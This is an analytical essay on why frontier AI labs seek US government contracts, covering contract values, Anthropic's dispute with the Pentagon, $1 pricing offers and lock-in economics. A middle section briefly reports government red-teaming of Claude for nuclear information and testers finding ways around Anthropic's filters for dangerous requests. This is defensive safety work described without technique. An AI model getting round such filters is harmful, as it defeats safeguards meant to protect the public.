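# Why Frontier AI Labs Seek Government Customers Despite Small Revenue

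## What governments buy from AI labs, and how little it earns

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four American labs hold the best-known contracts with the US government: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which has belonged to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. The labs sell their AI products mainly to businesses and individuals. Governments are a small market, and some of the deals bring in almost nothing, yet the labs compete hard for these customers.

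Competing for federal work takes time and money. Anthropic began building the necessary partnerships and collecting approvals in 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the US Department of Defense (which the current administration also calls the Department of War). One approval, a clearance to support top-secret projects, took 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also trained separate models for national security users. A company that does all this for one or two percent of its sales usually expects that share to grow or wants something besides the money.

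### The customers and the deals

Civilian agencies buy chat assistants for their staff, largely to speed up paperwork. In February and March 2026, the President ordered agencies to drop Claude, and the shutoffs that followed showed how widely agencies were using such assistants. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA were among those that cut off access. The Energy Department's national laboratories want models for scientific research as well as office work.

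Defense and intelligence agencies need models that run on classified networks and can handle classified subjects. Anthropic's Claude Gov refuses fewer requests about secret documents or military operations than the commercial Claude, and Anthropic's terms let government users, but not civilians, analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence. The Pentagon also pays for development work. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2025 that OpenAI's project would prototype AI "agents", programs that carry out mundane office tasks with little supervision.

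States buy on a smaller scale. OpenAI, which sells the product, reported that Pennsylvania state employees in a ChatGPT pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. Foreign governments are customers too, but the contracts that outsiders can trace through lawsuits and federal spending databases are American.

Governments buy much of the labs' AI through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a defense software contractor, agreed to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies on Amazon's cloud. Other contractors build Claude into their own products and sell those to the government.

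The main US deals came in quick succession. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov in March 2025. In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its existing work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the Treasury and others under the name OpenAI for Government. At the same time, it announced a Pentagon award of up to $200 million, as Breaking Defense reported in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had an award of up to $200 million.

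On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software prices for the whole federal government through a program called OneGov. In August 2025, it used the program to offer agencies ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025) and to reach an agreement with Anthropic covering all three branches of government.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use term, a clause that lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, even if the lab's own usage rules forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, the President ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon moved to impose a supply-chain-risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Late the same day OpenAI's chief executive,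 Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic sued on March 9. The district court largely sided with it in August, but in September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

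### Why a $200 million award is not $200 million of income

Press accounts of the July 2025 awards usually led with the $200 million figure. This is a contract ceiling, the most the government may spend under the contract, and actual spending can be far lower. The more useful figure is the obligated amount, which is the money the agency has legally committed.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 each to OpenAI and Anthropic when it signed their agreements, or one percent of each $200 million ceiling. The Anthropic figure comes from the contract database HigherGov, which reproduces the Pentagon's announcement. Both were "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the ordinary procurement rules and which agencies often use for prototypes. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement. Its complaint said the company would first help the Pentagon find and define possible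 uses and only "eventually" design a prototype service. Two million dollars is a plausible price for that first stage. The other $198 million depended on the Pentagon being satisfied with the work and choosing to pay for more.

Later records suggest that OpenAI's award was no firmer than the usual large technology contract, in which the government guarantees only a small part of a large headline sum spread over many years. Breaking Defense initially thought it was firmer, when the planned completion date of July 2026 was only about a year away. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the database entry for the agreement, still listed total obligations of $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026. By then, the Pentagon had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999.

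The entry covers a single agreement, so it leaves out anything else OpenAI earns from the Pentagon. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for training on its AI platform. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, more than the better-known award, with all of it obligated.

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million ceiling, the award would have equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. Spread over two years, it would have been 1 percent, and OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since. The amount actually obligated at signing came to about $1 million a year for each lab. Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least that much, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

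### The government's share of revenue

The most useful figure for any lab's public-sector business comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, in which the company's executives had to tell the court in March 2026 what exclusion would cost. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, stated that Anthropic had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing subscriptions and usage) from the public sector in 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He tied more than $150 million to existing and expected Pentagon contracts.

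The available measure for Anthropic as a whole is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not revenue already earned over a year. It stood above $19 billion in early March 2026, according to *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef as annual revenue surges* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news outlet Cryptopolitan. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that it had passed $47 billion by the company's next funding round, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates that figure to May. Half a billion dollars is about 2.6 percent of the March figure and 1.1 percent of the May figure.

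These percentages are estimates, and most of their flaws make the government's share of revenue look larger than it was. The half billion dollars was hoped-for revenue for 2026, while the March run-rate was measured early in a year of very fast growth. Anthropic also gave the number in a case where it had a strong reason to show that it stood to lose a lot. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a figure of $16.8 billion for the company's third-quarter revenue. At that pace, half a billion dollars a year would be around 0.7 percent of revenue.

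The government's share of Anthropic's revenue is hard to judge for two reasons. Anthropic books sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google at the full price the customer pays, including the cloud company's cut, which makes its total revenue larger than under a stricter count. Commercial sales can also depend on public money, as when a defense contractor pays for Claude in order to serve the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, treated such customers as a separate exposure in his statement to the court, and put the possible loss across the whole company in 2026 at multiple billions of dollars. That estimate includes losses that a dispute with the government could cause elsewhere in the business, so it is not a measure of what agencies pay.

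Anthropic published more detail on October 26, 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Fried picked out the prospectus figures on revenue concentration. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of about 5 percent each. That is about twice the share the entire public sector would have had on the most generous reading above. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of the three big cloud companies, where an agency buying Claude may be hard to tell apart from other customers. The estimate of 1 to 3 percent therefore still rests on the court declarations, not on a share that Anthropic reported to investors.

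The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. One anonymous source told the news site The Information in March 2026 that the company's new Pentagon deal would probably bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months, while OpenAI projected $30 billion of revenue for the year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* repeated the report. Even $30 million would be a thousandth of that projection. The estimate covers one contract and excludes sales to civilian agencies, states and foreign governments, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's revenue comes from governments. OpenAI filed for a share offering on June 8, 2026, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), but it filed confidentially, so its accounts stay out of public view until it decides to go ahead. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports its cloud business as one segment and doesn't list AI sales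 to governments separately.

### SpaceX earns a fifth of its revenue from the government, mostly from rockets and satellites

SpaceX looks like the exception. US government agencies provided about $3.7 billion, or one-fifth, of its roughly $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*. The revenue total includes past results from xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026.

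The work behind the $3.7 billion has little to do with language models. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main military launch program, and all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. It also sells the government Starshield, a satellite network for communications, reconnaissance and missile warning, and supports disaster recovery after hurricanes and wildfires. Washington Technology gives no figure for AI, but notes that the government's share of revenue would probably have been higher without xAI and X. This implies that those two businesses got a smaller share of their revenue from government than the rocket business did.

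Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported the same headline amount for xAI's best-known contract as the other three labs received. If the Pentagon had paid all of it evenly over two years, xAI would have collected $100 million a year, less than 3 percent of SpaceX's government revenue. That is a rough upper bound, and judging by the records for OpenAI and Anthropic, the real payments were probably much smaller. SpaceX depends on the government as a launch company, so its example cannot show that selling AI to agencies is already good business.

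### The plain commercial explanation

The labs may simply expect large government revenue later and be paying to enter the market early. Many suppliers lose money in a new market for a few years.

Anthropic's court statements support this explanation. Ramasamy reported that the annual run-rate from public-sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected it would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. A single partner's deployment at the Food and Drug Administration had an expected pipeline of more than $100 million. OpenAI's decision to set up a government initiative around an award that committed $2 million also makes more sense if the company was looking beyond that award, as Breaking Defense read it. In September 2026, as earlier cheap offers were running out, GSA announced discounted, usage-based pricing for ChatGPT, which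 would suit a supplier that hopes to earn more as usage grows.

This support is limited because a fourfold jump in one month from a small base may reflect a handful of contracts, and the five-year projection comes from the same litigation as the rest of the evidence. Even if the projection came true, government would remain a minor customer. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in 2026. If "multiple billions" meant $5 billion, government would supply little more than 1 percent of that revenue.

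Still, five billion dollars is reason enough for a sales team to pursue government contracts. Future government revenue is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's conduct in February 2026, when the company risked its whole public-sector business to keep two usage restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It cannot have been the deciding consideration for Anthropic at that moment, though it may well have been one of several. Whether it matters more to the other labs is harder to say, because none of them has faced the same choice in public.

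The hope of future sales is therefore the default explanation for why labs seek government customers. Another motive, such as reputation or influence, is worth adding only if it explains something that this hope does not.

### Three tests for the other benefits

Each proposed benefit faces the same three questions.

1. **Does the benefit require a sale?** A lab can lobby, advise officials or ask for faster permits without selling the government anything. If a lab with no government contracts could get the same favor, the favor is a poor reason to seek contracts.
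2. **Does it go to the seller alone, or to the whole industry?** An industry-wide benefit is a government favor that all labs enjoy, whether or not they sell to the government. A lab that bears the cost of serving agencies gains no advantage from such a favor over a rival that stayed away.
3. **Is there evidence that anyone obtained it?** Executives' hopes and critics' suspicions count for less than a recorded outcome, such as a customer won or a rule changed. Timing needs care as well, since a favor that arrived before the sale, or that the government had already promised to everyone, cannot be the sale's reward.

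Future revenue does well on the first two questions because it requires a sale and goes to the lab that makes it. The evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic's public-sector business was growing fast when the government cut it off, but the multiple billions were still a projection, and the government had committed only about $2 million to each of the best-known awards.

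## The labs' own reasons: national security and knowledge only governments hold

The labs explain their government work mostly in terms of national security and public service, though they put the emphasis in different places.

Anthropic puts competition between countries first. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He said military and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In August 2025, when Anthropic offered Claude to agencies for $1, Amodei similarly talked about keeping the country's competitive advantage in the GSA announcement. Ramasamy instead talked about giving federal staff the tools that private companies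 already had.

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government in June 2025, it emphasized administrative work. It promised to help public servants cut red tape, and it expected its Pentagon project to improve how service members get health care and how officials look at purchasing data, as well as to support cyber defense. By February 2026, OpenAI was emphasizing the military mission. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It also gives a more unusual reason, that OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published in September, emphasizes both cyber defense and public services. One of its examples is Georgia's Department of Revenue, which cut the time it needs to digitize a tax form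 from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes.

In February 2025 Google removed the part of its AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Two of its executives explained the change by writing that democracies should lead in AI development. One of them, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons. When Google agreed to classified work in April 2026, its spokesperson gave more mundane examples, including logistics, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

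xAI (2025) wrote about American technological leadership, faster public services and unsolved problems in science, and about giving something back to the country that made the company possible. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it did not bring up adversaries.

### A nuclear safeguard that Anthropic could not easily build alone

These statements leave out much of what a lab gains in practice from working with governments. A lab needs to know whether its model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, but many of the people who can judge this work for governments, and much of what they know is secret. Governments also have intelligence about how hostile states attack computer systems, and their national laboratories have supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Few commercial customers can offer anything similar.

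The best-documented case is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, NNSA experts began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Testers in such a setting can compare a model's answers with information that the company's own staff may not see.

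After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed whether each label was right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the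 process.

The company announced the results in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures are consistent only if roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, which leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. Finding no false alarms in so few prompts cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of three or four percent. Such a rate would be a nuisance in real use, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear matters has an innocent reason.

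Anthropic has also run the classifier on a portion of real Claude conversations. It wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught dangerous test questions from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. These results suggest that the safeguard works to some degree, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so it is unclear whether it works as well as it did in the test.

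Anthropic described the project as voluntary cooperation and did not mention a purchase. It also planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build the same safeguard with NNSA. But the work had some connection to sales. Axios described the partnership as a way to find out how to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings, which a supplier to intelligence agencies has to know.

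### Testing agreements do not depend on sales

Much of the other expert help reaches the labs through testing agreements. The main American partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

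A lab can learn a lot from government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found several ways around the filters that block dangerous requests. One of their discoveries led the company to redesign the filters instead of fixing a single flaw. In return, Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, internal documents and live scores from the filters, and the teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

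The American side of this exchange has since weakened. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. By November the office had been renamed CAISSI and had no permanent leader. Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

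An executive order of June 2, 2026 assigned national security agencies to measure how well frontier models can hack. The government asks participating labs for up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before the first outside partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Labs may therefore give the government more access than before and learn less from it.

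Being a supplier makes little difference to any of this. Months after the President ordered agencies to drop Claude, CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models, according to Transformer. In August 2026 the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the government's new voluntary cybersecurity tests, a person familiar with the meeting told Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. xAI, by contrast, had already held a Pentagon contract for almost ten months when CAISI announced a testing agreement with it. Hassabis has proposed separating testing from sales even more clearly. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes his plan for a standards body that would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test every frontier model before release in the United States, whether or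 not the lab had ever sold anything to the government.

### The Genesis Mission offers scientists and unusual problems

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up scientific research with AI, is closer to ordinary business. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists all four labs, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and Palantir. Google is contributing cloud infrastructure and AI tools, according to Reuters (2025).

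Anthropic proposed to give the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers, who would build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Possible uses ranged from speeding up permit reviews to giving early warning of pandemics. Anthropic also hoped to give Claude access to fifty years of the department's research, and to use what it learned from the collaboration to develop its tools. Much of this was still a plan, and the company wrote of "potential future arrangements".

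OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that sets up information sharing and leaves projects to later agreements. The company was fairly open about what it wanted in return. Its *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says that progress depends on close work with experts who can show where AI falls short, and on access to first-rate research facilities.

OpenAI already had some of both. More than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories had tried frontier models on problems in their own fields and given structured feedback. OpenAI had also installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that researchers across the NNSA laboratories share. OpenAI and Los Alamos designed tests of how AI can help people do practical work in a biology laboratory, which written questions measure poorly.

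The scientists seem to benefit. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had used ChatGPT to develop a preliminary fusion-research model in hours, work that could have taken months. Neither company has quantified what its models gained in exchange.

### What a sale adds

A sale also gives a lab experience of how its models are used day to day. Testers look for failures, while a customer's staff use the models for their own work, including problems that no public test contains. OpenAI agreed to send engineers with security clearances to help the Pentagon use its models, and xAI offers its government customers something similar. The Pentagon office behind the July 2025 awards also expected the companies to learn from the work, and improving their abilities was one of its aims, according to GovCon Wire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier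 AI products*.

This kind of knowledge does well on the first two tests, because a lab needs a working relationship with the customer to get it, and most of it stays with that lab. A lab that loses the customer can also lose the knowledge, as Anthropic could after the President's order. There is little evidence that any lab has gained much from it. But improvements that came from classified work would be hard to document in public, so the lack of published examples doesn't count heavily against the idea.

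There is good evidence that Anthropic got a nuclear safeguard and stronger filters from safety testing with governments, but it didn't need to sell them anything to get these benefits. CAISI works with at least five companies, and Anthropic offered its nuclear method to its competitors. A lab keeps the detailed findings about its own models, but its rivals can get the same service. Access to expert testers therefore gives labs a good reason to cooperate with governments but little reason to compete for their contracts.

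### How far to believe the labs

Any company that sells to the military can say it wants to protect the country, so actions that lose a lab money or contracts are better evidence of what it wants.

Anthropic has the strongest record here. Amodei wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party, which is perhaps close to all the revenue it expected from the public sector in 2026. The figure is the company's own, and Amodei didn't say what period it covers. Cutting off Chinese firms may also have slowed some competitors, as would the chip export controls that Anthropic supports. Its refusal of the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term is harder to explain as a business move.

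OpenAI and Google can point to smaller sacrifices. OpenAI said it initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. When it did agree to such work, it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, giving up a possible advantage over its rivals. Google left a $100 million drone-swarm program around the time it signed its classified deal, according to Tom's Hardware. That fits Hassabis's objection to autonomous weapons, though Google may have had other reasons. For xAI, there is little evidence besides its announcement.

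Skeptics can point to the terms of the labs' contracts. Google's contract requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks and gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that the contract is also reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract, announced on the day the government expelled Anthropic, allows all lawful uses, and its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that running the models on its own cloud, with its own safeguards, adds protection beyond the contract's wording.

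The labs' stated reasons are also very broad. Defending democracy, serving the public and advancing science could together justify almost any sale, from fleet maintenance to intelligence analysis, so an outsider can infer little from them alone about which contracts a lab would turn down.

Hassabis observed in 2025 that many capable models were available and that much of the technology had become a commodity. If the Pentagon can buy from several suppliers, one more adds little to national security unless its model is better or safer than what the Pentagon would otherwise use. Anthropic and OpenAI both believe something like this about their own products. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. An executive could believe that whether they sincerely cared about national security or mainly wanted the contract.

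On balance, the security motive looks real at Anthropic, which has given up a lot for it. At OpenAI and Google it is plausible, but hard to separate from ordinary commercial interest. Unlike the wish for expert testing, the security motive also explains why a lab would want the government to adopt its models, whether the government pays full price or $1. A lab can have its models tested without selling anything, but it can't strengthen an army or a cyber defense agency that doesn't use them.

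## Near-free prices and lock-in before rivals

Agencies have to start using a lab's models before the lab can gain anything from government use, and the labs made starting almost free. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their tools through OneGov for $1, and Google charged $0.47 per agency. xAI followed in September at $0.42, which brought the total price of all four to $2.89 for an agency.

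Prices this low also save time, because federal rules let officials make very small purchases without comparing suppliers. In GSA's September 2026 announcement, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. That averages about 28,000 people per order, so whole departments must have joined at once.

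GSA later raised the figure to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is close to the entire federal workforce, including the military, so it must include everyone with access to at least one of the tools, whether or not they used it. OpenAI said it had more than one million users, including state and local staff.

These offers could simply be free trials, in which an agency tests a tool and pays for it later if it is good. The more suspicious explanation is lock-in, where switching costs (the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier) keep a customer with a supplier even when a rival is better or cheaper. Feiner's *AI companies are chasing government users with steep discounts* described the low prices as a popular software playbook. Low initial prices fit both explanations, which differ in what should happen when the cheap period ends and when a customer tries to leave.

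### What followed the $1 deals

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were set to expire on September 30, 2026, and a month beforehand neither GSA nor the labs had announced what would replace them. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't expect the price to stay at $1. He thought suppliers would base the new price on how much agencies had used the tools.

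OpenAI settled first, with a new agreement that runs for 27 months, from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. It halves the price agencies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs measure usage. Agencies have no minimum order. OpenAI waived a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. OpenAI also opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which extends its reach to about 23 million people. Each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*.

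Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then, on October 27, agreed to a 40 percent discount on usage, again with no minimum. Google kept its $0.47 price, extending the offer to mid-November and then to February 28, 2027 (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). xAI's offer still had months to run. The table gives the terms in late November 2026, as listed in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" means "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI).

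| Lab | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Runs until | Eligible governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

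The table doesn't show whether OpenAI is now cheaper than Anthropic, because the two labs charge different list prices and their models can use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) points out that GSA's documents also don't state a price per token or the list price to which OpenAI's 50 percent discount applies. A fixed discount protects an agency less than a fixed price when the supplier can raise the list price.

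The new deals could bring in substantial revenue. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that the discounts will save governments $1 billion. If that sum is 40 percent of the list price and covers the whole agreement, governments would pay $1.5 billion for Claude usage listed at $2.5 billion. Those payments would average about $670 million a year over roughly 27 months. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate, so this calculation shows only the scale of business it may have in mind. But the estimate does suggest that Anthropic expects to charge for Claude rather than keep giving it away.

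### What the labs gave up

GSA claims that OneGov's AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. That is about $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. The labs almost certainly spent much less than $1.4 billion on winning government customers.

Since agencies paid almost nothing, the claimed saving of $400 per employee must be close to the ordinary list price that GSA assumed for each employee's access. GSA hasn't explained its method, so the exact comparison is unknown. The lab's own costs are for computing power to answer questions, plus support, security work and sales staff. An employee who never logs in can add $400 to the claimed savings while costing the lab next to nothing, but a programmer who runs agents all day could cost it far more than $400.

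The figure probably overstates the government's benefit as well. At full price, many agencies would have bought licenses for a few teams or none at all, so they saved $400 only on the licenses they would have bought anyway. The offers are easier for the labs to justify because providing the service costs them less than the list price, and a year of mostly light use may be a fairly small investment.

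### How a free year makes leaving expensive

A team that uses an AI assistant to review long technical documents can learn within a few weeks which instructions produce a usable summary and which mistakes to look out for. Only some of this knowledge helps with other models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts when its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), cut off Claude in March 2026. One FDA employee said the decision would wipe out 18 months of work, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

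People then build up projects in the tool, with background documents, saved instructions and earlier conversations that don't move neatly to a competitor's product. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it.

The agency's technical staff then connect the model to other software. They write code that sends documents to it, set up access rules and test the results. A new model may need different instructions and will make different mistakes, so the staff have to repeat some of the tests.

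Security approvals also protect labs that already have them, though more against newcomers than against OpenAI or Google, which also sell to agencies. A cloud service for federal agencies must be authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security review program, or be in the process of getting authorized, and the agency needs its own authority to operate the system. Approval takes long enough that the labs announce each stage of it. For example, Claude for Government has approval at FedRAMP's High level, while Claude Enterprise was still under review for the Moderate level in October 2026. GSA encourages agencies to reuse one another's authorizations, which makes it easier to switch to another approved supplier.

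The slowest change is the loss of skill inside the agency. If an assistant writes the first draft of every report, fewer employees practice writing them. If the supplier's engineers maintain the assistant's connections to the agency's systems, the agency may end up with nobody who can judge a rival's offer. By then, a rival's model has to be better by enough to justify the full cost of switching.

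### The economics of the second contract

In markets with switching costs, suppliers compete less for a single sale than for the customer's future business, according to a 2007 survey of research by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer. Suppliers charge new customers little, sometimes less than cost, and charge existing customers more, a pattern the survey calls "bargains-then-ripoffs". Suppliers don't necessarily get rich this way, because competition for new customers can push up the early discount until it offsets most of the later profit.

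Invented numbers make the limits clear. Say an agency has 10,000 users, and moving each of them to a different supplier would cost $150 in retraining, lost time and technical work. When the free year ends, a rival offers an equally good product at the ordinary competitive price. The current supplier can charge more than the rival, but if it asks for over $1.5 million more in total, the agency saves money by leaving:

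10,000 users × $150 = $1.5 million

If the next contract lasts 27 months, as OpenAI's does, the most the supplier can add is about $5.56 per user per month.

Suppose the free year cost the supplier $1.2 million, or $10 per user per month, and the ordinary price just covers the cost of serving the agency, so the extra charge is the supplier's only profit. To break even, it must collect $1.2 million of the possible $1.5 million, which means keeping 80 percent of the users. If agencies leave or stay as a whole, it must win the renewal at four of every five agencies like this one.

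The result depends heavily on the assumed switching cost and ordinary profit. If switching costs only $100 per user, the supplier can recover at most $1 million and loses money even if every user stays. If the ordinary price already includes a profit of $2 per user per month, the supplier earns up to $204 from each user it keeps over the 27 months and needs to keep only 59 percent of them to break even. A free year is therefore much less risky for a supplier that makes a good profit at its ordinary price, even where lock-in is weak.

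The example also assumes that the rival charges a normal price. At the end of 2026, Google and xAI were still charging less than 50 cents per agency. With an offer like that available, the agency in the example would pay its current supplier at most about $5.56 per user per month, well below the $10 it costs to serve a user. OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn much from lock-in until those offers end, unless agencies think their models are better or expect Google's price to jump.

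### The rule on buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines "buying-in" as making an offer below expected cost while planning either to increase the contract amount after winning or to get follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The regulation warns that this may reduce competition or lead to poor performance. It doesn't ban low bids, but it requires government contracting officers to prevent the supplier from recovering its losses through later pricing, and recommends that they get a price commitment for as much of the program as practical.

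The first OneGov deals gave agencies little of that protection, judging by their public terms. According to the government software distributor Carahsoft, Google's customers would have to renew "at a per user price", which it didn't specify. OpenAI's price would depend on the number of users, and Anthropic's page gave no renewal terms. The rule's safeguard against recovering losses also rarely applies in this market, because it covers later contracts on which officials analyze the supplier's costs, and they seldom do that when they buy commercial software.

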